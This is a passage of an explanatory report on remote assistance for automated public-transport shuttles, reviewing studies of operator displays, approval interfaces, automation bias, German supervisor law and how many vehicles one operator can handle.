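The basic view is the forward camera, with side and rear views beside it. Letting operators turn or zoom a camera helps them examine a puzzling object, but it can also disorient them. At a robot rescue competition in 2002, an operator turned his robot's camera to look at something and forgot to turn it back. He drove the robot into the crowd because he thought the camera was facing forward when it was pointing 90 degrees to the left. A display can reduce this risk by clearly showing where the camera is pointing and returning the camera to the centre before the vehicle moves.

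A map shows the bend behind the shuttle, the next stop and the streets that a detour could use. Mutzenich and colleagues conclude in their review that an operator should have both a map, which is better for knowing where a vehicle is, and video, which is better for knowing what surrounds it. However, a map may not include roadworks that began that morning, so the operator needs to see when the map and the video conflict about whether a lane is open.

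The display can also draw boxes over the video around objects that the driving software has detected. These help the operator find small or half-hidden objects and show how the software has interpreted the scene. A box labelled "queue" around the delivery van would show at once why the shuttle was waiting. But the boxes repeat the software's mistakes. The review notes that software trained on too narrow a range of pictures may learn that pedestrians walk on legs and fail to recognise wheelchair users. An operator who looks only at the boxes would then miss them too.

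A line marking the planned path shows the operator what the shuttle intends to do. If the line stops behind the van, the shuttle is waiting, and if it bends into the opposite lane, the shuttle is preparing to pass. A short list of faults helps the operator tell technical problems from traffic problems. The list should stay short because details about working parts, such as a healthy battery, don't help the operator get the shuttle past the van.

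Roadside sensors can cover areas that the vehicle's own sensors cannot. *Empowering Autonomous Shuttles with Next-Generation Infrastructure* (Ochs, Yazgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade fair demonstration with two bus stops, a pedestrian crossing and one automated shuttle. A laser scanner in the ceiling of each stop detected people and tracked their movements. The stop sent their positions to the shuttle by radio and sent the number of people waiting to a control centre, where a remote supervisor could see the shuttle's position and heading in a view from above. If a parked delivery van blocked the shuttle's view of a street, a similar sensor there could show the remote operator what is coming on the far side of the van. This would work only where the city had installed a sensor, and delivery vans also park on streets without one.

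### A prototype for a transit control room

*Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles in Public Transport* (Kettwich, Schrank and Oehl, 2021) describes a seven-screen workstation for automated shuttles. The top three screens show video, with the forward view always in the middle. Below them, one screen shows the state of a single shuttle, another lists disturbances with the steps for resolving each, and a third shows the map. The last is a touchscreen set into the desk. The operator can use it to mark points for a new path, but not to overrule the vehicle's own safety functions.

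Twelve men who worked in German public transport control centres tried the design. All had at least four years' experience. Because of the pandemic they took part by video call, clicking through a mock-up that had still pictures in place of moving video. They dealt with three disturbances:

- A fault limited how far the shuttle could steer. They had to mark a path to the nearest car park that avoided sharp turns, tell the passengers and call an engineer.
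- A sensor reported a possible obstacle. They had to confirm from the pictures that nothing was in the way and let the shuttle continue.
- The door could not close. They had to identify the object in the doorway as a suitcase and call the cabin to ask passengers to move it.

The participants rated the workstation's usability at 5.5 out of 7 and their workload between 3.5 and 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 21. Their ratings of their own situation awareness averaged only 3.0 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, which is not statistically different from the midpoint. Kettwich and colleagues consider their criteria satisfied for such an early design, but one criterion was high situation awareness, which a midpoint score doesn't show.

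Ratings for anticipating what would happen next were lowest for the possible obstacle, at 3.2 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for the steering fault and 4.2 for the suitcase. The possible obstacle also depended most on examining the road, and a still picture can't show whether anything is moving. Tests with video might well have produced better ratings.

The comments are more useful to a designer than the scores. Five of the twelve said they liked the video. Three wanted cameras they could move or zoom, and two wanted a view from outside the vehicle to help with the blind spot. Three wanted the most important disturbances to stand out, and one of them suggested putting passengers' emergency calls first. Several wanted fewer screens, and one of them said a single monitor was enough. Four said the number of passengers in the vehicle was missing.

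### Looking after passengers from a distance

Drivers and on-board staff look after passengers partly by glancing in a mirror or listening. On a shuttle without staff, a remote operator relies on interior cameras, an intercom and an emergency button instead, and may be busy with another vehicle.

A remote operator can easily miss a passenger's fall. A shuttle that brakes hard for a cyclist may avoid a collision but throw a standing passenger to the floor, and the fault list would stay empty because nothing on the vehicle has failed. The display could automatically show the interior camera view after hard braking. The operator should check it before letting the shuttle move again, since a second jolt could injure someone who is getting up. Seats or other passengers may hide a person on the floor, so a passenger count could help. If the count is one and the camera shows an empty cabin, the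 operator has a good reason to call.

Doors are easier to monitor, but problems with them are not always easier to fix. The suitcase was a simple problem because passengers could move it. If nobody is aboard, or nobody answers the intercom, the agency has to send someone. A coat or bag strap caught in a closed door may be too thin for a sensor to detect, so the camera needs to cover the door from an angle that would show it.

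A wheelchair user may need a ramp, a clear space and a secure position before the shuttle sets off. The interior camera can show that the chair is in its space, but not whether its brakes are on or a strap is tight. The operator can ask, but a passenger who cannot hear the intercom or speak needs another way to communicate, such as a text screen with large buttons. The operator cannot fasten a loose strap remotely, so an agency that removes staff from its shuttles must decide who will do this.

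Remote operators may also have to respond to harassment and fights. In their review, Mutzenich and colleagues recognise that other passengers may pose a risk to someone travelling without staff, and suggest that a call button may be preferable to constant audio monitoring because of privacy. However, a button only helps if a frightened passenger is willing to press it in front of the person causing the trouble. Agencies could also let passengers send a silent message from a phone.

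Interior monitoring can show a remote operator that a passenger needs help, but it doesn't let the operator help in person, as someone on board could. Kettwich and colleagues point out that an operator can call an ambulance for an injured passenger but cannot give first aid, which could be fatal if the passenger is alone. They propose a loudspeaker on the outside of the vehicle, through which the operator could ask passers-by for help. Cameras may also miss smoke, a faint voice or a medical emergency that looks like sleep.

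### Thirty-four engineers and a memory task

In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) tested a working version of the seven-screen design in a simulator. They analysed data from 34 people aged 23 to 31 with the engineering qualifications that German law requires of a technical supervisor. In each trial, a simulated shuttle stopped and requested help.

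One shuttle had stopped at a puddle that reflected the surrounding buildings, and needed only clearance to continue. Another was stopped behind a parked vehicle, as in the van example, and the participant had to mark a path around it through the oncoming lane. A third faced a closed road and needed a new route. None of these problems involved the passengers.

The researchers also tested how participants coped with other work at the same time. In some trials, a recorded voice read a digit every five seconds. In the "1-back" condition, participants said whether it matched the previous digit, and in the harder "2-back" condition, they compared it with the digit two before it. Every participant dealt with each problem in both conditions and without a memory task.

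| Average result | No memory task | 1-back | 2-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept the request | 7.0 s | 6.2 s | 6.1 s |
| Time to resolve it: puddle | 33.4 s | 29.4 s | 34.0 s |
| Time to resolve it: parked vehicle | 50.8 s | 47.2 s | 54.3 s |
| Time to resolve it: closed road | 46.3 s | 45.3 s | 54.1 s |
| Self-rated awareness (−5 to 13) | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Self-rated workload (1 to 21) | 6.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 |

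The time participants took to accept a request did not differ significantly between conditions. On average, they took significantly longer to resolve a request in the 2-back condition than in the 1-back condition, by 6.8 seconds. They also took 3.9 seconds longer than with no memory task, but this difference was not significant. Schrank and colleagues conclude that more mental load makes people slower, but participants were slightly faster with the easier 1-back task than with no memory task.

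Practice is a likely explanation. The trials without a memory task always came first, so everyone had already solved all three problems before the digits started. The researchers did balance the order of the 1-back and 2-back trials, so the 6.8 seconds is the most trustworthy estimate of the time that extra load adds.

The awareness scores need care as well. They come from a questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which combines three ratings:

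awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

A memory task increases the demand on attention almost by definition, so the score can drop even if the participant understands the street just as well as before. Part of the fall from 7.6 to 6.0 may just reflect the rise in workload, measured again by a second questionnaire.

The study did not measure how often participants made an unsafe decision. The experimenter had walked them through all three problems beforehand, and driving on was the right decision at the puddle. A harder test would sometimes put a real hole under the water, or a child behind the parked vehicle, and count how many people still gave clearance. Participants accepted requests quickly, in six seconds, partly because they had only one vehicle to watch and knew it would soon ask for help.

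Neither German study can show that this workstation is better than another. Kettwich and colleagues mostly compared ratings with the midpoint of a scale, but people might have rated a much simpler display just as highly. Schrank and colleagues compared levels of mental load while everyone used the same screens, so their results show how load affects people at this workstation. To learn whether the display itself helps, researchers would have to give people the same scenes on two displays and compare the results. The two studies do show that people can learn such a workstation quickly and use it to solve routine problems in under a minute.

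### Boxes over the video

*Evaluation of Different HMIs to Improve Operator Hazard Perception* (Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner, 2024) compared displays in an experiment connected with the automated shuttles in Kronach, Germany. The project there aims to replace the stewards on board with remote operators. Each of the 37 participants sat at three large monitors with a steering wheel and pedals and watched 15 half-minute videos of real streets, nine of which contained a hazard. They saw some videos unaided, some with boxes drawn around potential hazards, and some with boxes and a warning sign.

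The boxes made the task feel easier: participants rated its difficulty at 2.2 for both kinds of aided video and 2.7 for the unaided videos, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). Adding the warning sign made no measurable difference. Ratings of how critical the situations were did not change significantly, so there was no sign that the boxes made ordinary streets seem more alarming.

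Participants were also more likely to name the right hazard with the boxes. The effect was small and came mainly from indirect clues, such as a toy car lying between parked cars, which suggests that a child may be nearby. These clues are small on a screen and easy to overlook. The boxes made no significant difference to how often participants identified people who stepped out suddenly or wandered towards the road looking at a phone, perhaps because most participants spotted those people anyway.

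A box around an object shows the operator where to look but not why. Six participants found the boxes misleading, and seven did not regard an empty pushchair or parked bicycles as a hazard. A label such as "child may be near" might help, but the software would have to infer this correctly.

This is better evidence for a display than a usability score because it includes a comparison and measures what people noticed. It is still preliminary. The analysis of identifications appears to treat 333 answers from 37 people as independent, which would overstate its certainty. Srinivasan and colleagues recorded reaction times but did not analyse them in this paper. The participants were also acting as remote drivers, who have less time to find a toy car without help than an operator studying a stopped shuttle.

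### A vest that vibrates

Other researchers have tried conveying information through touch instead of sight. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a haptic vest with eighteen students and research staff at Cranfield University in England, who monitored a simulated automated car and a drone. In the car trials, up to three of eight surrounding vehicles converged on the car at 15 metres a second, almost at once. The vest vibrated at a different place on the wearer's back for each direction of approach.

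Participants used the screens alone, the vest with the screens switched off, or both. They then reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order, and filled in questionnaires on awareness and workload. For the car, the average awareness score was 21.3 with the screens, 23.7 with the vest and 25.5 with both. Across the car and drone trials, awareness scores were significantly higher in both vest conditions than with the screens alone. Workload barely differed between conditions.

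The awareness score again comes from SART, but Wang and colleagues also analysed its parts separately. Understanding was significantly higher with the vest and screens together than with the screens alone, so combining them did more than change how demanding the task felt. The vest alone did not significantly improve understanding.

But the vest told participants the direction of each approaching vehicle, which was a large part of what they had to report, while people using only the screens had to find the vehicles in four camera views. Arrows on the screen might have helped just as much. A fair test of touch would give both groups the same directions, one through arrows and the other through vibration.

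People rated their awareness higher with the screens off, which should also make an agency cautious about self-ratings. Someone who feels three clear vibrations may be confident of having noticed everything, and would not know about a pedestrian the vest failed to signal.

The vest suits remote assistance less well than the results suggest. At 15 metres a second, a vehicle covers the roughly 50 metres from its starting position in just over three seconds, so the automation would have to react before an operator could. An operator with five shuttles would also need to know which shuttle a vibration on the left shoulder referred to. The vest may be most promising for a narrower use, such as drawing attention to the rear camera of the one shuttle that the operator is already helping.

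### Summaries of what just happened

All these displays show the present, but the most useful evidence about the van may be a minute old. If the operator had seen its driver walk away with a large parcel, it would be easier to choose between waiting and passing. In their review, Mutzenich and colleagues propose that an operator could request a short video of the moments before the vehicle asked for help. The proposal is untested, and they acknowledge that the current picture may sometimes be more useful than the recording. Replaying a minute of video also takes a minute, so the system would have to speed up the video or pick out the important moments.

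A language model could write a summary from the same recording that the operator could read in a few seconds, such as "Van parked for 70 seconds, driver left with parcel, oncoming lane clear." But the summary would look complete even if it omitted the cyclist, and "oncoming lane clear" may be out of date by the time the operator has read it. Participants in the Coventry simulation usually did what the vehicle's text messages suggested, so operators might well trust a fluent summary too.

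A safer design would show the time beside each statement and link the statement to the video that supports it. The summary could cover only what has already happened, and operators would use the live video to check the oncoming lane. To find out whether summaries help, researchers would need to show operators the same scenes with and without them, put errors in some of the summaries, and count how often the operators noticed the errors.

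## Proposing a manoeuvre for the operator to approve

Once the remote operator understands why the shuttle has stopped behind the van, the operator has to tell it what to do next. The operator could plan a way round the van unaided, but approving one of the options computed by the vehicle is usually quicker. However, the operator may check less when approving an option than when planning the manoeuvre.

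### From a blocked lane to a moving shuttle

The exchange starts when the shuttle's planning software computes several options. The shuttle could wait for the van to leave, cross the solid line to pass the van and then return to its lane, or reverse and take another street. Reversing is a poor option here because the shuttle would be backing towards a bend with six passengers aboard.

The aid then removes options that fail fixed tests, such as whether the path is wide enough for the shuttle, and ranks the rest by delay, comfort and risk. Removing an option matters more than ranking it low, because the operator may never think of an option that isn't shown. The list should always include "wait" and "none of these", since a list of manoeuvres implies that one of them is right.

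The operator can approve the first option, edit it to leave more room beside the van's open doors, or refuse it because the van's driver is walking back. A refusal leaves the shuttle stopped in a live lane, so the aid should follow up, such as with a reminder after 30 seconds.

Before the shuttle moves, it has to check the instruction against the traffic as it is now. The oncoming road user must be far enough away when the shuttle pulls out:

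distance needed = d + vt + m(u + v)

Here d is the length of the opposite lane that the shuttle uses, u is the shuttle's speed, t is the time the shuttle takes to cover d, v is the speed of the oncoming road user, and m is a safety margin in seconds. While the shuttle covers d, the oncoming road user covers vt. When the shuttle returns to its lane, the two must still be m seconds apart at their combined speed.

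The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the German ordinance on approving and operating autonomous vehicles, provides a suitable margin. Where a vehicle has to give way, for example at a junction, the ordinance generally requires a calculated time to collision of more than three seconds. If the shuttle needs 25 metres of the opposite lane and drives at 10 km/h, passing takes nine seconds. An oncoming cyclist riding at 18 km/h must be at least 93 metres away when the shuttle starts to pass. This is the sum of the 25 metres of lane, the 45 metres the cyclist covers in nine seconds, and 23 metres for the three-second margin at their combined speed. A car driving at 50 km/h must be at least 200 metres away.

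If the operator watches the video for ten seconds before approving, an oncoming car at 50 km/h comes 139 metres closer. An approval that means "go now" is out of date almost at once. Approval works better as permission to cross the centre line when the oncoming lane is clear, which lapses after a minute or if the van moves. The operator then judges whether the van is parked and whether crossing the line is reasonable, while the shuttle measures distances and speeds, which people judge slowly and badly on video. This only works if the shuttle's sensors can detect traffic far enough past the van.

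### What the operator specifies, and what can still go wrong

An operator can instruct a vehicle in several ways, which differ in how much they leave to the software.

| What the operator does | What the operator specifies | What the software still decides | An error that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "Is the van parked?" | One fact | Manoeuvre, path, speed and timing | The answer is right, but nobody asked about the cyclist |
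| Chooses "Pass on the left" | The manoeuvre | Path, speed and timing | Operator and software understand the command differently |
| Picks a proposed path | One of the paths on offer | Speed and timing | Every path on offer is unsafe |
| Places waypoints | Points to drive through | The line between the points, speed and timing | The points are fine, but the line between them clips the kerb |
| Draws a path | The whole line | Speed and timing | The line is clumsy, or traffic moves into it |

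Further down the table, the operator specifies more of the geometry and has more chances to make a manual error. Further up, most errors are errors of judgement, and a single tap can have large consequences, for example when the operator uses it to instruct the vehicle to ignore a detected object.

The wording of a question also directs the operator's attention. An operator asked whether the van is parked will look at the van. Asking "Is anyone using the opposite lane?" would draw their eyes to the cyclist, but they might then miss the van driver coming back. With a command or a proposed path, the operator decides what to look at, which helps an experienced operator more than a new one.

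### What German law requires

The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the German Road Traffic Act, which parliament last amended in May 2026, sets out the duties of the vehicle and the supervisor. When the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, as the shuttle would by crossing the solid line, it must propose possible manoeuvres for continuing the journey once it has stopped in a minimal risk condition with its hazard lights on. It must also supply data that let the Technical Supervisor assess the situation and decide whether to release the proposed manoeuvre. These provisions don't specify a number of options, a ranking or a display.

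For other problems that the vehicle cannot solve alone, the Act does not require it to propose a manoeuvre. The vehicle need only request a manoeuvre from the supervisor in good time, let the supervisor specify one, and carry it out by itself. An agency should therefore not assume that a vehicle with German approval will suggest a solution every time it stops.

The supervisor must assess the alternative manoeuvre, and must release the vehicle for it once three conditions hold:

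- The vehicle has indicated the manoeuvre by a visible, audible or other perceptible signal.
- The data from the vehicle allow the supervisor to assess the situation.
- The manoeuvre does not endanger road safety.

The supervisor must release a stopped shuttle when the proposed manoeuvre is safe, and does not have to find the best one. This duty applies only when the data are adequate. If the forward camera has frozen, the supervisor should get a working picture or send someone, however plausible the proposal looks.

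The supervisor must also contact the passengers without delay whenever the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition. With the van, this means speaking to six people at about the time the supervisor should be studying the opposite lane. A recorded announcement might reassure the passengers first, but lawyers would have to decide whether it counts as contact.

The ordinance adds rules about leaving the minimal risk condition. A vehicle without conventional driving controls can leave it only when the supervisor initiates the departure. Even if the van drives away after 40 seconds, such a shuttle must wait for the supervisor. Normally the supervisor must finish investigating the stop first. But if the stationary vehicle endangers traffic, the agency must remove it from the road immediately, and the investigation can follow, using the stored data. After a defect, a person must drive the vehicle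 manually until the defect is repaired.

The supervisor needs an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification in a relevant field, training from the manufacturer, and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. Helpers can release manoeuvres too, if they have a suitable licence and at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. They must train with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical test that includes simulated disruptions.

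The Act requires the vehicle's keeper, here the agency, to store the number and times of all releases, the commands sent to the vehicle, and connection details such as delay. Its list doesn't include refusals or what the supervisor had on screen. An agency that wants to learn from wrong approvals should record both, because a release looks the same in the log whether the supervisor studied the street for 20 seconds or tapped the button by reflex.

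### Stavanger's bus asks before changing lanes

In the van example, the operator approves a rare exception after the vehicle has stopped, but on the automated bus in Stavanger, Norway, approval is part of ordinary driving. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that the bus, an eight-metre electric Karsan e-ATAK, needs permission from a control centre to change lanes or overtake. Operators can follow it by camera over a 5G network, using software from the Norwegian company Applied Autonomy.

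According to the same report, the road authority gave permission to run the bus without a safety driver after just over three years of service with one. A representative of the authorities, who will not be a driver, is to ride along to help passengers and deal with unforeseen problems. The service was to start "later this month" on a route considerably longer than the existing 2.6 kilometres. A Danish magazine based this account on electrive's report, and it describes a plan, so it does not establish that the service began on time.

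The existing route has traffic lights, roundabouts and a tunnel, and the bus typically drives at about 40 km/h. At that speed it covers 67 metres in the six seconds that participants in the German workstation study took just to accept a request. The Stavanger operator must therefore already be watching when the request arrives, or the bus must slow down and wait behind the obstacle. Teknisk Ukeblad doesn't report which of these happens, how long operators take, or how often they refuse.

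The refusal rate would be particularly useful to know. Asking the operator to approve every lane change gives them a say in each one, but the right answer to many of these requests is yes. An operator who has approved 200 sensible lane changes has had almost no practice in refusing one.

### Commands on a tablet

In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) designed a touchscreen interface for giving commands to a vehicle. They assume that the software can usually identify why the vehicle has stopped, so the screen shows commands for that problem, such as "Bypass from Left" for an obstacle. A second tab lists all the commands, in case the software has identified the wrong problem. An indicator shows whether the vehicle, a remote assistant or a remote driver is in control.

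In video calls, fourteen people clicked through a prototype made of 175 still screens. They dealt with a police roadblock, a busy junction and an obstacle in the road, trying different commands for each. Twelve of them had extensive experience of operating unmanned ground vehicles, many in the army, and two had helped to develop remote operation systems.

Thirteen of the 14 participants considered commands a realistic and desirable way to guide a vehicle, though four of the 13 added that it depends on the situation. One estimated that commands would be enough in seven cases out of ten. Overall usability averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 7, almost exactly the average of 21 earlier studies of other systems. Information quality scored 3.5, somewhat worse than the earlier studies' average of 3.0. This is probably the most important score for someone who has to approve a manoeuvre.

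Participants' comments showed how a short command can mislead. Five wanted the "Progress Slowly" command to work differently or be clearer. One of them asked whether the vehicle would roll a little and stop or move a fixed distance, and he suggested showing the distance on the video. At the busy junction, four people preferred a steering wheel to commands. One of the four wanted to be able to swerve if a motorcycle appeared and objected that drawing a route creates "something static in a dynamic world".

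Participants saw only still screens, so they could not judge the speed of other vehicles, and the study could not test whether people approve safe manoeuvres. The prototype also had few ways to handle errors. Tener and Lanir leave open whether commands save time or improve safety. For example, an operator who taps "Bypass from Left" in two seconds may still have to watch the shuttle for another 30 seconds.

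### Picking, placing and drawing a path

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of guiding simulated cars through road works on a three-lane road. The 23 participants, aged 18 to 28, had no experience of remote control. They picked one of up to three paths that the software proposed, clicked waypoints, or drew a path by dragging the mouse. In each trial, they had two minutes to help one to four cars.

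| Average result | Proposed paths | Waypoints | Drawn paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (20-point scale) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability (0 to 100, high is good) | 82 | 65 | 58 |
| Distance from lane centre (summed score) | 96 | 132 | 130 |

Participants clearly preferred the proposed paths, and they left the most requests unresolved when they had to draw paths. They were also more satisfied with proposed paths. The abstract reports lower satisfaction, but according to the results section, low scores on that scale were good. The advantage comes partly from needing fewer inputs. Without zooming out, a participant needed at least three inputs to get one car through with proposed paths, seven with waypoints and ten with drawn paths.

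Colley and colleagues use the distance from the lane centre as a proxy for risk, because the simulated cars avoided collisions by themselves. This is a weak proxy, since a shuttle driving down the exact centre of the opposite lane towards a cyclist would score almost perfectly. The measure probably also favours proposed paths, which generally follow the lanes, over anything a person clicks or draws.

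The software always offered at least one suitable path, which is the study's most important limitation for an approval system. Colley and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend proposed paths as the default, with waypoints as a fallback. Participants' comments suggest that the fallback would have to be conspicuous. One participant asked for an option to reverse at any time, although the software had offered it throughout.

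*Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, by Nick, Käppler and Deml at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, compares drawing a path and setting waypoints with the simpler task of labelling an obstacle. The 18 participants watched videos of six real streets, filmed on a rainy day, in which a vehicle supposedly needed help. On a touchscreen that showed the road from above, they drew a path round the obstacle with a pen, tapped waypoints, or labelled the obstacle as free space, a static object or a dynamic object.

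| Average result | Label the obstacle | Draw a path | Place waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 28.1 s | 33.6 s | 36.3 s |
| Workload (1 to 21) | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Usability (1 to 7, high is good) | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

The differences in time were not statistically significant. Labelling had a significantly lower workload than either alternative, and participants rated drawing as significantly more usable than waypoints. According to the abstract, workload and usability did not differ significantly, which contradicts the results section. Labelling is also a smaller task, because the operator only tells the vehicle what the van is, and the vehicle still has to find a way past it.

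Nick and colleagues conclude that designers should drop waypoints, whereas Colley and colleagues found them better than drawing. The equipment may explain much of this disagreement. In Karlsruhe, people drew one short line with a pen on a still diagram and pressed a button when they had finished. In the road works simulation, they dragged a mouse along a much longer route, and the car began to follow each line as soon as they released the button. An agency should test both methods on its own screens before choosing.

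That button matters for safety as well as comfort because it gives the operator a moment to look at the whole path before the vehicle acts on it. If the vehicle moves as soon as the operator's hand lifts, the operator can't approve the path beforehand and can only correct it afterwards.

Both experiments measured effort and preference, but not whether the chosen manoeuvre was safe. A participant who accepted the first proposed path without looking at the road would probably have done very well in the road works simulation. Agencies can use these results to make an interface less tiring, but not to show that it leads to better decisions.

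### Wrong approvals and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, or to do nothing because the machine has given no advice. Human-factors researchers call acting on wrong advice an error of commission, such as when an operator approves a path into a cyclist's way. They call failing to act because no advice was given an error of omission, such as when the aid lists only ways past a van and the operator doesn't call a passenger who has fallen.

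Operators who approve proposals quickly usually have stronger reasons than laziness. Most proposals are good, so accepting them quickly saves time and usually does no harm. A line drawn past the van also guides the operator's eyes along the path, perhaps away from a cyclist still outside it. Traffic queuing behind the shuttle makes a ready answer welcome.

Participants in the Coventry simulation usually intervened when the vehicle's message prompted them to. An agency wants people to do this when the message is right. But the number who would follow a wrong message matters most at the approval step, and the result can't show that.

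Better software does not necessarily reduce the number of wrong approvals by much. If the aid makes N proposals, a share w of them is wrong, and the operator catches a share c of the wrong ones, then

wrong approvals = N × w × (1 − c)

Suppose the software makes 1,000 proposals, 5% of them wrong, and the operator catches 80% of the mistakes. The operator then approves ten bad manoeuvres. Suppose an update then cuts the wrong proposals to 1%, and the operator, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches only 20% of them. The operator still approves eight bad manoeuvres, only 20% fewer than before, although the software makes 80% fewer mistakes. These catch rates are invented and unsuitable for planning a service, but an agency that knows only the software's error rate cannot tell how many bad manoeuvres its operators approve.

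To measure c, researchers could mix wrong proposals with right ones in a simulator and count how many of the wrong ones people approve. They would need a comparison group that handles the same scenes without proposals, because people working alone make mistakes too. The wrong proposals should also be as rare as they would be in service, because if a third of them are wrong, participants will soon check every proposal.

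### Letting the vehicle refuse

Under German law, the vehicle can reject a manoeuvre from its supervisor, which is a good defence against slips. If the operator's hand jerks and the drawn line runs into a wall, the shuttle can detect the wall and stay where it is.

The vehicle's veto over an approved path is much weaker when the vehicle made the mistake. If its sensors missed a cyclist when it proposed the path, they may well miss the cyclist again when it checks the approval. The operator approved the path partly because the vehicle suggested it, and the vehicle accepts the approval because its data show no danger, so both checks rely on the same faulty data. A separate sensor with simple braking software would be a more independent check, though it might brake for harmless objects such as a plastic bag.

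Designers also have to decide when the operator should be able to overrule the vehicle. Tener and Lanir propose allowing this for a logical constraint, such as a solid line or a shadow that the vehicle has misclassified as an object, but not for a clear physical obstacle, such as a wall or a deep puddle. This principle is sensible but hard to apply, because vehicles often request help because they can't distinguish the two. A harmless puddle, like the one in the German workstation study, can look the same as a deep one on camera, so the operator may not be able to distinguish them either.

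The veto also does not catch a manoeuvre that is safe but useless. In the road works simulation, the cars avoided collisions but did not check whether a path would lead them out of the road works. A shuttle could pass the van safely and then stop in front of a closed street, where it would need a second approval to get back.

When the vehicle refuses an instruction, the operator needs to know why. Three of Tener and Lanir's participants observed that operators focus so heavily on the video that they may miss a warning at the edge of the screen. A refusal should therefore appear on the video, at the spot where the vehicle detected the danger. Otherwise the operator is likely to send the same instruction again.

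### Showing the street before the proposal

An aid could show the operator the street first and its proposal only after the operator has formed a view. In the case of the van, the operator might answer on screen whether anyone is in the opposite lane and whether the van's driver is in sight before the path appears. The operator would then compare the proposal with what they had already noticed. If the two conflict, the screen could highlight the difference.

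None of the three interface studies tested this order. In the tablet prototype and the road works simulation, suggestions appeared immediately, and the Karlsruhe participants received no proposals. The Road Traffic Act provisions that require the vehicle to supply data and a proposal don't specify which comes first.

In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, people needed 20 seconds or more to judge relative speeds. Adding that time to every approval would keep the shuttle standing past the bend for longer, with no benefit if a harmless shadow had caused the stop. It makes more sense to delay the proposal only for manoeuvres that enter the opposite lane, cross tram tracks or ignore a detected object. An operator who has ticked "lane clear" a hundred times may also tick it without looking, so the questions should sometimes have a different answer.

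### Asking a second person

If the operator catches 80% of wrong proposals and a second person independently catches 80% of the rest, the ten bad approvals in the example fall to two. But the second person is rarely independent. If they see that a colleague has already approved the path, they may look less carefully and catch only 30%, which leaves seven. The second person should therefore see the street and the proposal, but not the operator's answer.

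A second person checking a manoeuvre looks through the same cameras as the first, so a cyclist hidden behind a van is hidden from both. The check also takes that person away from other vehicles, and they need time to understand the scene. For a blocked lane on a quiet street, the delay may well be worse than the risk the check removes. A second check is easier to justify before someone tells a vehicle to ignore an object it has detected. The German ordinance lets helpers release manoeuvres on the supervisor's behalf, which spreads the work, but its rules on supervisors don't require two people to agree.

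Someone in the vehicle would be a more useful second person than another operator in the control room, because they have a different view of the scene. The representative on board in Stavanger might see a cyclist whom the cameras miss, although Teknisk Ukeblad doesn't mention such a role. Tener and Lanir suggest that passengers could describe things the operator can't see, but caution that some passengers, such as children or drunk people, cannot make safe decisions. An operator could still ask a passenger whether the van's driver is coming back, and treat the answer as one more piece of evidence.

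## Dividing one operator's attention among many vehicles

An operator who supervises five shuttles is not watching the other four while approving one shuttle's path around a van. The number of vehicles an agency can assign to one person depends on two limits: how many vehicles a person can watch closely enough to notice trouble, and how many requests for help a team can answer before vehicles wait too long. People quote both as "vehicles per operator", although one number can be several times the other.

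### How many vehicles one person can watch

Estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to 12, according to Bogg and Birrell's *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025). Bogg and Birrell attribute much of this range to experiments in which participants both watched the machines and helped them, because the result then depends on how long each problem takes to solve. Participants in their Coventry simulation therefore only watched.

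In Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), participants had the highest situation awareness with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micro-manage, misjudging situations and calling for interventions that the vehicle didn't need. They took 13 seconds on average to respond.

The two accounts differ on nine vehicles. According to the paper's abstract, people can manage temporary surges of up to nine without significantly worse performance. According to the university, performance "dropped considerably" at nine. Both could be true, since a large drop among 24 people may not be statistically significant. But the experiment didn't include a surge, such as going from five vehicles to nine when a colleague leaves the desk. Each fleet size had its own 15-minute trial, so a participant with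 nine vehicles had nine from start to finish. An agency would do better to plan for five to seven and test nine in its own control room before relying on it, even for short periods.

It is also unclear whether the number of vehicles set the limit. Each vehicle produced problems at about the same rate, so a larger fleet meant more problems per minute as well as more pictures. The pictures also got smaller because they shared one 50-inch screen. With five vehicles, participants faced a problem about every two minutes. Five shuttles that each needed help every two hours would produce a problem every 24 minutes. An operator might manage more than seven such shuttles, or might get bored and notice less, an effect that a 15-minute trial can't reveal.

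Fifteen employees at the truck manufacturer Scania supervised ten simulated automated trucks driving between two freight hubs. They kept the trucks evenly spaced and dealt with problems such as a bathtub in the road and a failed sensor. Several participants said they could easily monitor ten trucks if nothing else needed their attention, but they worried about multiple problems happening at once. Several also missed alerts, and several expected the job to become boring.

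The Scania participants' favourable view of supervising ten trucks need not contradict the Coventry result, because they were doing a different job. They had alerts, a list of vehicles and a diagram of the spacing, and they mostly waited for an alert instead of scanning ten videos. One problem, road works that slowed the trucks, triggered no alert and was harder to diagnose. The researchers did not compare fleet sizes. The favourable view comes from participants' comments about the task, not from a count of the problems they caught, and the missed alerts are a reason to doubt it.

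### How many requests a team can answer

If vehicles ask for help reliably, nobody has to watch them all. Suppose each shuttle asks for help every two hours on average, and each request takes three minutes. Forty requests would fill an operator's two hours, so one operator could serve 40 shuttles only if the requests arrived one after another. In practice, two may arrive together, followed by ten minutes with none.

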